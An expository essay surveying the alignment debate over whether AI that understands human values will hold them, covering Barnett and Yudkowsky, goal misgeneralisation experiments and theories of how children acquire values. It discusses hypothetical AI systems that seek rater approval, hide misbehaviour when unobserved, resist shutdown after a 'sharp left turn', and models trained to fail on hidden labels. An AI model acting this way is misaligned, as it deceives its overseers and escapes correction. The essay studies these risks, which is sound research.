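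The reply admits that nobody knows how reward makes people want something for its own sake, rather than just wanting the reward or other people's approval. It suggests that reinforcement learning may simply produce this kind of wanting, in which case machines trained in a similar way might have it too. It also treats the danger of pursuing a learned score too hard as a kind of overfitting, where a system fits the quirks of its data. If so, a machine that accurately tracked its uncertainty about the score might limit the damage. Nobody had tested either suggestion on a machine powerful enough for the danger to be serious.

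### Alignment by default

If a network's concepts depend mostly on its data, people and machines that learn from the same culture should form similar concepts. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope expects AI systems, like people, to occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, partly because they train on text that people wrote.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri extends the argument from concepts to values. He notes that accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal features, such as detectors for curves. Values are built out of concepts, since a machine that wanted paperclips would need a concept of a paperclip. He asks why the pressures that made the concepts alike would not also affect which concepts a system values. He imagines octopuses that have invented the transformer, the neural network design behind current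 language models. They would have needed computers, chip factories and worldwide supply chains, which require cooperation on an enormous scale, so he expects them to have reasonably human values by then. He concludes that alignment researchers should act as good parents and find out how to apply to language models whatever tends to make people kind, joyful and wise.

Viteri also sets out objections to his view. Large models fresh from pretraining seem rather alien, and computers differ from brains in speed and perhaps in how they learn. He has not shown that cooperation requires human values, since one can imagine a civilisation of paperclip-makers that coordinates very well. He is most concerned about timing. A fast enough machine might be able to destroy humanity long before it needed to cooperate with anyone, so he expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise unless people intervene.

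John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave the most hopeful possibility its usual name, alignment by default. In this scenario, developers carry on much as they do now, and a large model learning to predict the world forms a concept of human values because it helps to predict what people do. A modest amount of further training then makes this concept the system's goal. Wentworth put the chance of this outcome at roughly 10 per cent, which was a personal judgement rather than a calculation. Despite the name, he thought the default much more likely to fail. Even if the model has a concept of human values, further training could make something close to it the goal instead.

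### How much a trained model saves

Description length gives an exact way to say what a trained model contributes. Let *V* be a function that judges outcomes as people would. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(V), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *V* from nothing. If a trained model *M* is already available, what matters is K(V | M), the length of the shortest program that produces *V* when it can consult *M*. The two quantities obey

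K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + c,

where *c* is a small constant. One way to describe *V*, in other words, is to describe *M* first and then say where in *M* to find it. Human values are as complex as they ever were, but developers have already paid for *M* in order to predict text, so what remains to specify may be very short.

Suppose that writing *V* out in full takes eight million bits, and that *M* contains about a million internal quantities, one of which tracks *V*. Twenty bits are enough to identify one item among 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so pointing to *V* takes 20 bits, plus a short instruction to read that quantity. If *V* were instead spread over 1,000 of these quantities, their addresses would take 20,000 bits. Instructions for combining them would take more, but the total could still be far below eight million.

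A short pointer can still be unsafe. Changing any one of its 20 bits makes it point to a different quantity, so a pointer is fragile in the same way that Arbital says a nearly complete description of value is. Most wrong addresses would lead to something useless, such as a detector for commas, and developers would quickly notice. Quantities that resemble *V* would be harder to catch. A model trained on human writing probably also represents what a rater would approve, what sounds virtuous and what most people claim to value. If each of these is among the same million quantities, each also has a 20-bit pointer. A standard way to favour simple hypotheses gives each one a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so all four goals would start with the same weight.

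Training data can then favor the wrong goal. Suppose raters label 1,000 actions as good or bad and get ten wrong because polished accounts of those actions misled them. "What the rater would approve" fits every label. *V* fits only 990, so a description of the labels in terms of *V* must also list the ten exceptions. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten items from 1,000, so the list takes about 78 bits. To compensate, *V* would need a pointer 78 bits shorter than its rival's, but the rival's pointer is only 20 bits long. More labels of the same quality would widen the gap. With perfect labels, both goals would fit equally well, so the labels would favor neither.

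A neural network's goals are not set by counting bits like this, so the example cannot be used to estimate how likely failure is. It does show that a shorter pointer to human values helps only if the pointers to the wrong goals stay longer. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* discusses the similar problem of picking out what is true inside a model rather than what a human believes, and credits Collin Burns with an excellent argument that a fairly small number of bits would specify the truth. Developers would still need a procedure that finds those bits and not the ones for human belief, which may be just as few.

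### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have already solved much of a problem that earlier writers considered hard. He has in mind Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on alignment. His argument runs as follows:

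1. MIRI's researchers thought two things would be hard: specifying an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about maximising that function.
2. Specifying the function, which is the value identification problem, requires more than an AI that understands human values. Such an AI might lie or stay silent, whereas the function has to give answers that people can see and use.
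3. The function needs to match ordinary human judgement, and not some ideal that people themselves could barely grasp.
4. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, comes close to this standard. It usually answers ethical questions sensibly and does what its users mean rather than what they literally say.
5. Value identification is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers made it sound, and they should now expect alignment as a whole to be somewhat easier too.

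Barnett claims that GPT-4 can judge whether an action fits human values, not that it cares about those values. For instance, before the household assistant tidied the desk, a short program could describe the desk to a language model, ask whether the family would mind, and show everybody the answer.

Barnett's evidence about what MIRI thought comes from MIRI's own essays and talks. In 2017 Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett relies on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* for the standard of ordinary human judgement. In that essay, Yudkowsky writes about capturing the judgements that "you would make" about your mother's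 rescue. Yudkowsky has also written that when he calls alignment difficult, he means it is hard to get an AI that almost certainly will not kill everyone, not that it is hard to match human values exactly.

Much of the argument's force comes from timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky welcomed a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that had been true, a machine able to explain human values would have arrived too late for anyone to use its help safely. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. A later reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* similarly wrote that people in the field knew in 2007 that a superintelligence could extract human values, but that this was no use because it would have killed them. By 2023,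 the reviewer added, a language model could do an approximate job without killing anyone.

### Yudkowsky's reply and Barnett's rejoinder

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve. He considers making an AI predict well straightforward in theory, and shaping what it prefers hard. Better prediction, he wrote, helps with preferences only as much as smoother ball bearings would help somebody build a perpetual motion machine. In his argument, the complexity of human values makes shaping preferences even harder, because developers must get a large and precise structure into the AI's preferences when they have no reliable way to put even something simple there.

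Barnett replied that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was answering. His essay had said explicitly that MIRI's researchers did not expect AI to misunderstand human values. It was about a function that people could consult and use, which he considered a separate achievement from an AI's private understanding. Another participant suggested a summary that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In it, Yudkowsky holds that an AI will not come to care about human values by chance, because they are a small target. Barnett answers that the target now has a very short description, because a program can call GPT and ask what is good.

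Yudkowsky and Barnett agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT-4 predicts human judgements surprisingly well and that he did not foresee this. Barnett accepts that getting an AI to care about the function remains unsolved, and he thinks there is little strong evidence about how hard that will be. Yudkowsky rejects Barnett's account of what MIRI considered difficult. He also rejects the inference that alignment will be easier because an AI can predict human judgements well. The first disagreement matters less, and Barnett himself says that it makes little difference whether MIRI was wrong ten years earlier.

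One critic pointed out that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger lacks the context of the decision, could not take it all in and thinks far more slowly than the machine. A language model inside the system has none of these handicaps. These advantages would make the model a much better adviser than the stranger, but they don't give the machine a reason to take its advice.

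Another comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* raised the problem of near misses. A better model of the world makes every goal easier to point to, including goals developers do not want, so knowing that goals are easier to point to barely helps predict which one training will select. This is a stronger objection to Barnett's optimism than the telephone call, because it applies no matter how good the judge is.

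Other critics doubted that human-level judgement would be good enough. People's answers to questions about values differ from their values, and a system that searches hard for approving answers will look for those differences. Suppose that a language model wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. A family that consults it about a dozen plans will probably never see a mistake, but a machine that submits a million bad plans will get about 100 approved. Barnett's standard therefore seems reasonable for an assistant that occasionally asks for advice, but much less so for a system that treats the model's approval as its goal.

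A further comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, describes it as a large setback that AI is arriving through deep learning, because networks trained this way are so opaque. He would see it as a small improvement if language models ended up at the centre of advanced AI, since sentences people can read might then play an essential part in its thinking. But he would not put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather install concepts such as corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the system, and he thinks these are absent from everyday human life and so from the training text. Another participant in the discussion answered that people do write about these concepts, so a language model could supply a first definition of them as well. If that is right, corrigibility has a short pointer too, and the difficulty is again making the system follow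 it.

### Can developers connect the judge to the goal?

The argument resumed in October 2024 in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Barnett now argued that caring about a particular function is a simple goal, even when the function expresses something complex, because developers can connect the function directly to the AI. Yudkowsky objected that any such function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it consists of a person pressing a button, a machine whose goal is to have the button pressed may drug the person or build a robot to press it. He granted that a perfect judge might simplify some approaches to alignment, but thought they would still fail because nobody can get an AI to aim at anything in particular.

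Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control. He argued that checking work is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use AI tools with no goals of their own to help. This is plausible for work whose faults show up on inspection, but less convincing where the machine can predict the consequences of a plan much better than its supervisors can. The tools would also have to be trustworthy themselves.

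A participant in the 2024 discussion illustrated the disagreement with a story about cultured meat. Alice wants cells that she can grow in vats, and estimates that they would need about 500 genetic changes. Bob tells her that researchers have published a formula for scoring genomes, so her target now has a short description. Alice agrees that she would know what to put into the genome if she could edit it, but she cannot, and having the formula does not produce those changes in her cells.

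Someone replied that the story fits AI only if developers have no idea how to use what a system has learned to direct its behaviour, and that several plausible methods now exist. The two stages of current training at least give Bob a better case than he has in the story, because developers can use a language model's judgments as reward for another model and so change how the second model behaves. Alice has nothing comparable for her cells. The comparison would still favour her if the second model learned only to get high ratings from the first.

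Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, is willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences. He thinks the question was always whether powerful systems would care robustly. They would have to generalise correctly, for example by not simply maximising human approval, and keep caring when they ran for a long time as agents and under much greater pressure to get results. He said one thing that would change his mind is a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

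A year after his essay, Barnett stood by its content but regretted wording that had made it easy to misread. He restated its main point, writing that around 2015 many people expected developers to give an AI a precise goal, which it would then pursue literally and to extremes. Language models do not usually behave like this, and mostly carry out instructions as their users intend. *Alignment is proven tractable* makes a similar case with an example in which a child asks a language model how to find the farm where the family dog has gone to live. The model correctly infers that the dog has probably died, and tells the child to ask their parents. *Alignment is proven tractable* concludes that alignment is now tractable but not solved.

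The Outcome Pump would have failed completely on the child's question, because its instructions included nothing about how parents talk to children about a pet's death. The language model's answer is good evidence that human writing can supply what a programmer would never think to specify. It is much weaker evidence about the model's motive, because a kind answer was also the most likely to earn approval, so a model trained only to seek approval would have had no reason to answer differently.

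## The case that a system can know human values without holding them

Barnett's critics can accept that a language model judges human affairs well and still doubt that this is good evidence of what the model, or an agent built on it, will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of this view. The argument has four steps:

1. Training that rewards prediction favours accurate beliefs, including beliefs about what people value.
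2. No comparable pressure corrects a system's preferences.
3. Many different preferences lead to the same behaviour in training.
4. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of the preferences that produced it.

Imagine three copies of the household assistant. The first cares about the family's privacy, the second wants the family's approval, and the third wants to avoid being returned to the shop. All three leave the letters shut whenever someone might find out they had opened them, so a developer who reads months of their records cannot tell them apart.

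### What training corrects

Almost nobody disputes the claim about beliefs, and Barnett's own argument depends on it. A language model that predicted that people enjoy strangers reading their mail would mispredict passages in many novels and court reports, and pretraining would adjust its weights after each error.

The claim about preferences is more contentious. Yudkowsky makes it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, the list of reasons for pessimism that Turner was answering. He argues that questions about the world have roughly one set of right answers, so when a system believes something false, "reality hits back" and training can correct the error. Training does not similarly correct a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares likens competence to a well that many kinds of training slide into, because systems can learn the same lessons about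 accurate thinking from very different tasks. He argues that competence does not determine what a system uses it for, and he sees no similarly strong pull towards what people want.

"No comparable pressure" is too strong, because developers penalise conduct they dislike, and this changes whatever produced it. If the assistant opens letters out of curiosity and developers train it on the family's complaints, the curiosity may well weaken, but somebody has to notice the opened letter first. In pretraining, predictions are checked against the next word of the text, which the model cannot influence. It can influence a rater, however. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A more defensible claim is that training corrects a preference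 only where it leads to behaviour that a judge sees and recognises as bad.

One critic of Soares suggests that goals have an attractor of their own, the aim of empowering people, which means keeping them able to get whatever they turn out to want. A system could pursue this aim without a detailed account of their values. He concedes that pessimists could more plausibly say that a system's own power attracts it more strongly. He also argues that goals improve along with understanding, so an assistant that values privacy will leave a medical file closed once it learns what the file is. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, notes that this argument assumes the system already has a robust motive to be helpful. Such a motive could guide it through many new situations, but the pessimists doubt that it has one to begin with.

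### Bensinger's genie

The pessimists' slogan comes from Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Its narrator summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The machine did not hate him, and it was clever enough to understand the wish and strong enough to grant it, but it did not care what he meant.

Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, who thought that a machine could not be both powerful and badly confused about its instructions. Loosemore argued that if it took "maximise human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip, it would misunderstand too much else to ever become dangerous. Bensinger replied that the machine need not be confused at all. He had in mind a seed AI, a simple first version that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Its programmers must give it a goal before it can understand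 what they really want, and understanding them later gives it no reason to change that goal. They could instruct it to become friendly as soon as it can work out what friendliness is, but they would first have to define "friendliness" in code, and any mistake in that definition would carry over into the superintelligence.

People have read the essay in two ways. On the common reading, a machine may know what people want and still have a different goal, so the hard part is making it care about anything its designers choose. Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, reads it as a warning about a machine that cares too much about the goal it was given and pursues it exactly as written, whatever the programmers meant. If Barnett is right, the mistake was in the programmers' description of the goal, and a language model that judges outcomes sensibly would help prevent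 it. The model's judgment would help much less if the common reading is right.

The details favour Barnett, because Bensinger writes about programmers who specify a utility function. Someone objected in the later discussion that this makes the title misleading, and that an argument about hand-written goals does not apply to language models. But the central point does not depend on how a system got its goals. Learning what people want will not redirect a system unless it already has some motive to do what they want. The timing has changed since Bensinger wrote, because pretraining now supplies the understanding early enough for developers to use it while a system's goals are still forming.

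### Natural selection and contraception

Human evolution is the usual evidence that a mind can understand the standard that shaped it without adopting it. Natural selection favoured ancestors with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who passed on more copies of their genes, either directly or through relatives. Sex is pleasurable because it led to children. People now understand this, but the knowledge does not turn them against contraceptives, as MIRI's 2017 research agenda observed in a passage that *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes.

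In Soares's account, apes ate because they were hungry, and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, yet they did not start eating for the sake of fitness, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation. He expects AI to follow the same course. He imagines a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains a system to answer moral questions correctly and to let its operators remove it from video games, and decides that alignment was easy after all. Then the system becomes able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. In what Soares calls a sharp left turn, its skills carry over to the new situation but its acceptance of shutdown does not, because surviving is useful for almost any goal it might have.

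Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, by acting on the genome and so on the brain's learning process and reward circuitry. Each person's goals then formed over a lifetime of experience, and an AI's training is much more like that lifetime than like evolution. In a forum discussion, he estimated that human learning should supply about 66 per cent of anyone's expectations about how learned goals relate to a training standard, and evolution about 4 per cent, with the rest coming from fields such as economics and machine learning. One of his reasons is that billions of people have grown up, each with somewhat different rewards and surroundings, while the species evolved only once.

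Human lifetimes are more encouraging evidence than evolution, though people do not just pursue whatever their brains reward. Pope argues that a person who grew up with dogs and loves them would be very unlikely to rid the world of dogs if given enormous power. But he also expects most people to refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward and killed everyone else, so their values differ from the reward that helped to form them. He claims that the two are predictably related. A developer could use that relation, but would first have to find out what it is for a machine. One critic replied that people are born with their reward circuitry, and that developers who have to search for an equivalent are in the same position as evolution. Pope answered that people blind from birth lack the innate rewards connected with sight and still acquire human values, so the process cannot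 be very delicate.

Pope makes two further objections in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. The first is that selection could not make early humans want genetic fitness when they had no concept of it, whereas AI systems encounter human values throughout their training. The second is that evolution could not punish a craving for ice cream because the ancestral environment contained none, but developers can punish an AI for conduct they dislike. The first objection is a serious difficulty for Soares, because the analogy concerns motives that formed before the relevant concept existed. The second covers only temptations that developers can stage, and Yudkowsky worries most about a system's first real chance to overpower its operators, which nobody can safely include in training.

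Contraception shows that a mind can understand a standard without adopting it. But this one case cannot show how often that happens in AI systems that learned about human values before they learned to act.

### Are human values an accident?

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could easily have ended up with other values. For example, people wince when they see a rock land on somebody else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that ancestral primates needed to predict one another, and that each already had a working model of a primate brain in its own. They suggest that natural selection reused that brain to imagine what others felt, and that observers came to feel some of the pain they imagined. An AI starts without a humanlike brain to reuse, so it has to learn from the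 outside that stubbed toes hurt, and it can learn this without wincing when it sees someone else get hurt.

Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all human beings helped end slavery, and they are not confident that humanity would have ended it otherwise. They conclude that raising an AI like a child would not be enough to give it human values, because culture had its effects by acting on one particular kind of brain. Viteri, by contrast, expected even his octopuses to have reasonably human values by the time they could build computers. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad, but not shocked, if only one alien species in a hundred cared about outsiders. They think such care is even less likely to arise by itself in an AI trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems.

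They admit that the story about wincing is a guess and that the truth is probably more tangled. Even if the story is right in every detail, it would show that a mind developing separately from humanity would probably not arrive at human values. But a language model learns from the writing of people whom these accidents have already shaped, so several critics argue that it starts much nearer to human preferences than a randomly chosen goal would be. French is also full of historical accidents, and models learn it easily. The problem with this reply is that a model has to know French to predict French text, but it does not obviously have to be kind to predict what kind people will do.

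### The agent that ignored the coin

Experiments on small game-playing agents show most clearly how an agent can stay skilled while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

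This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little of the intended reward because it acts as if it were pursuing something else. The reward was correct, since the agent always received it for reaching the coin and never for going right. But the reward could not separate the two goals, because pursuing either one earned the same amount in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows formally that training under it may produce the wrong goal.

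In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had never settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference came from the network's own tendencies. A third agent got points only for opening chests with keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this gained it nothing. It had come to treat a means as an end, a confusion also present in the learned rewards in Marklund and colleagues' work.

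A moved coin often lies on the agent's route anyway, so raw scores can overstate how well the agent seeks the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. *CoinRun* suggests that this small advantage may come just from avoiding lava and monsters and not getting stuck.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. However, the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. To do the same for the three household assistants, a developer would have to train them in situations where respecting privacy loses the family's approval, and reward them for respecting it anyway.

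CoinRun also doesn't fully support the pessimists' claim that a system can know its designers' goal and ignore it. The agent learned from the pixels of a game and didn't know what its designers wanted.

### A language model that kept its knowledge

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model to fail after further training, even though it had the knowledge to succeed. They labelled a set of multiple-choice questions A or B, regardless of the answer. They then fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 responses from two invented characters. Alice answers A-labelled questions correctly and refuses B-labelled ones, and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

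The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original Gemma's 65 per cent, while its accuracy on the same questions with a B label fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training on B-labelled questions instead led the model to answer as Bob and ruined its performance on A-labelled ones. Three other models showed the same pattern, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. In a further experiment with questions marked by year, a model trained on 2025 questions underperformed on questions marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions did not improve its performance on 2027 ones.

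A developer who tested this model only on A-labelled questions would have seen steady improvement. But the researchers had deliberately given the model both characters, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not how often ordinary training produces one. Refusing certain questions also falls well short of having a goal. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation with a failure that needs less deliberate setup, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave across many subjects.

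Barzdukas and colleagues also work out what reward does to policies that earn the same amount. Suppose a model behaves as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of the mixture and earns *r*ᵢ on average, and the mixture as a whole earns *r̄*. Each share depends on a score *η*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(*η*ᵢ). Training that climbs steadily towards higher reward changes the scores at the rate

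d*η*ᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. Among the policies that tie for best, the one with the largest starting share grows fastest. For example, a mixture might start with 30 per cent on a caring policy and 20 per cent on an approval-seeking policy, both of which earn 1. The other 50 per cent misbehaves and earns 0. The average is then 0.5, so the caring policy's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and the approval-seeking policy's at 0.10, and the gap keeps widening. If their starting shares were swapped, the approval-seeking policy would pull ahead.

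This simplified picture is only a rough guide to real networks, which do not keep a fixed set of policies. But it shows why the argument about human text matters so much. Both policies earn the same reward, and in this picture training strengthens whichever one pretraining favoured. Further training of a real network could therefore strengthen either an inclination to actually care or an inclination to please whoever is reading, depending on which one pretraining left.

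### How much good behaviour proves

The last step of the pessimists' argument concerns evidence, and Bayes's rule gives it an exact form. After a record of good behaviour, the odds that an assistant cares about privacy, as opposed to wanting approval, are

P(cares | good) / P(approval | good) = [P(good | cares) / P(good | approval)] × [P(cares) / P(approval)].

If an assistant that cares and one that wants approval would both certainly behave well in training, the ratio in the first bracket is 1 and good behaviour doesn't change the odds between them. It does count against assistants with other goals. Suppose an assistant starts with a 10 per cent chance of caring, a 10 per cent chance of wanting approval, and an 80 per cent chance of having some other goal that would soon have led it to behave badly. Consistently good behaviour rules out the last possibility and raises the other two to 50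 per cent each. That is substantial evidence that the assistant cares, but another year of the same observations would not raise the chance any further.

Barnett accepts in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, or might even be lying about its motives. He finds these possibilities less plausible than the simpler explanation that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of trained models do, and much as one would expect in a person. This is a claim about the formula's second bracket, the odds before anyone has seen the assistant behave. He adds that success with GPT-4 does not immediately imply that systems smarter than humans will be easy to align.

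Soares does not think a language model's good answers to moral questions are much evidence either way. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he says, but a greatly enhanced chimpanzee would not necessarily be more likely than a greatly enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for genetic fitness. He wrote this in 2022 so he could point to it when people later cited such answers against him. He admits that, inconveniently for his view, most of the early warning he expects is evidence people have already seen, so anyone it has failed to convince will probably stay unconvinced until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So might seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can only hope to recognise those thresholds when he sees them.

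## How children acquire values, and what carries over to machines

Pope, Viteri and van Merwijk all rely on the fact that most children grow up sharing many values with the people around them. Whether a machine could do the same depends on what causes this in children. The main cause might be the culture, the rewards a child happens to receive, or motives the child has before learning any culture.

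### Learning the norms of a group

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello are leading proponents of the view that children acquire norms through imitation, teaching and sanction. Suppose a girl joins a new school. She sees that younger pupils avoid the back table, and an older pupil explains that it belongs to the final year. When she sits there anyway, the other pupils ignore her for the afternoon. A month later she tells a newer pupil to move. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes the psychology behind such behaviour as a set of mechanisms for learning local rules, following them, and punishing people who break them. Much of this seems to happen quickly and without deliberation.

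The girl might avoid the table only because she dislikes being ignored. To hold the norm as a value, she would have to feel that sitting there was wrong. Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, observes that people's beliefs about what is good or bad readily change how things feel to them. Someone who learns what is in a stew may suddenly find the taste revolting. Carruthers thinks this tendency is an evolved adaptation, because hunter-gatherers had to take on their tribe's values quickly, including its tastes in food, its fear of local predators and its norms. If he is right, people inherit a way to get from representing a value to holding it, which a machine could lack even if it learned all the same beliefs.

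Psychologists disagree about how much of people's capacity to follow norms is inherited. On the standard theory, genes supply both the ability to process rules and the motivation to follow them. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that the evidence better supports a cultural theory, which starts from what people do (they comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them) and attributes more of the underlying psychology to learning. An AI system might learn from its training what children learn from their culture, but developers would have to find a substitute for anything children inherit.

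### A friend's smile

Turner and Pope's shard theory, published in 2022, emphasizes each person's history of rewards. It describes human values as influences on decisions, called shards, that are each active only in particular contexts. In their account, a child starts with some crude innate rewards, such as pleasure at sugar, and a brain whose detailed wiring is mostly random. Rewards then build the shards over a lifetime.

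CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, uses a friend's smile as its example. In a boy's case, the steps would be these:

1. He tells a joke and his friend smiles, which activates the reward centre in his brain.
2. A process called credit assignment picks out the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend and telling the joke.
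3. His brain strengthens those thoughts and generalises them, so that they and similar thoughts occur more readily in future.
4. The result is a friendship shard. When the friend is nearby, it inclines him to spend time with the friend again.

By then the boy wants his friend's company and need not be thinking about smiles or his own reward centre. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) applies the same reasoning to heroin. Most people know it would be intensely rewarding, yet they avoid it because their existing values influence the decision first. Someone who thinks ahead can see that addiction would ruin the other things they care about.

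Udell suggests that the brain's credit assignment may be very crude. The brain might strengthen whatever was active in the 30 seconds before a reward but not just before that. A baby who gets a lollipop after crying and reaching for something red would then become more likely both to cry and to reach for red things. Since many things regularly accompany a reward, a learner should end up with many overlapping values. Udell finds this encouraging for alignment, because a machine could acquire some human values among many strange ones, rather than all or none of them.

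He also admits that shard theory has no good explanation for why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment. He thinks the theory will probably turn out to be wrong. The example also has a gap at its first step, which assumes that a friend's smile is rewarding.

### The wish for approval

Byrnes has worked on that gap for years. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Turner says that Byrnes's picture of the brain had an enormous influence on shard theory. Byrnes says more than shard theory does about the innate rewards themselves. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he describes a reward function with dozens of parts, some of which concern other people.

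Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) attributes much human kindness to two of these social drives. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same reaction in the special case where the friend is thinking about them. It makes people want others to like and admire them, and over time it produces pride and a self-image that they try to live up to. Both drives reverse towards enemies, so people may enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to provoke them.

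Culture then determines what earns approval. In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines that Carol deeply admires Doris, who cares about honesty, loyalty, or baggy jeans. Carol enjoys doing whatever Doris values because she expects Doris to think well of her for it. The same desire for approval can therefore produce either a moral principle or a taste in clothes.

Carol may also get angry with Ella, who does the opposite, to show Doris where she stands. A reader objected that this works only if people already see anger at an offender as a sign of commitment, so the wish for approval cannot have started the practice. Byrnes replied that the practice could start in ordinary conflicts. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse. After seeing many such quarrels, people learn to infer what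 someone values from what makes them angry. The reader found this plausible, though Byrnes had not worked out how the brain comes to treat someone as an enemy. Byrnes thinks that small groups of neurons record whether a person is a friend or an enemy, but acknowledges that nobody has identified them yet.

### Peers, psychopaths and the norms of London

Byrnes had used an earlier version of these ideas in his exchange with van Merwijk about natural value learning. Van Merwijk gave the example that children learn from parents and other adults that theft and racism are bad. Byrnes replied that a child whose peers all steal, never get into trouble and talk about how great it is may well come to feel the same way, and just hide it from adults. As a boy, Byrnes himself had downloaded music illegally through Napster, an early file-sharing service, without telling his parents, because they considered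 it theft. He also wanted clothes much too large for him because his friends wore them.

These are anecdotes, and Byrnes acknowledges that some children look up to their parents and want to be like them. But the anecdotes describe one way teaching by correction can fail. His parents taught him that they disapproved of illegal downloads, and he responded by hiding them. Similarly, a household assistant that opened letters only when no record existed would have learned from its family to hide the behavior rather than stop it.

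Van Merwijk worried mainly that machines might generalise differently from people. Byrnes was more concerned about differences in reward. As an example, he wrote that high-functioning psychopaths can understand and imitate the norms of the culture they grew up in but don't want to follow them. If so, even a human brain and a human upbringing can produce someone who understands a society's values well without holding them.

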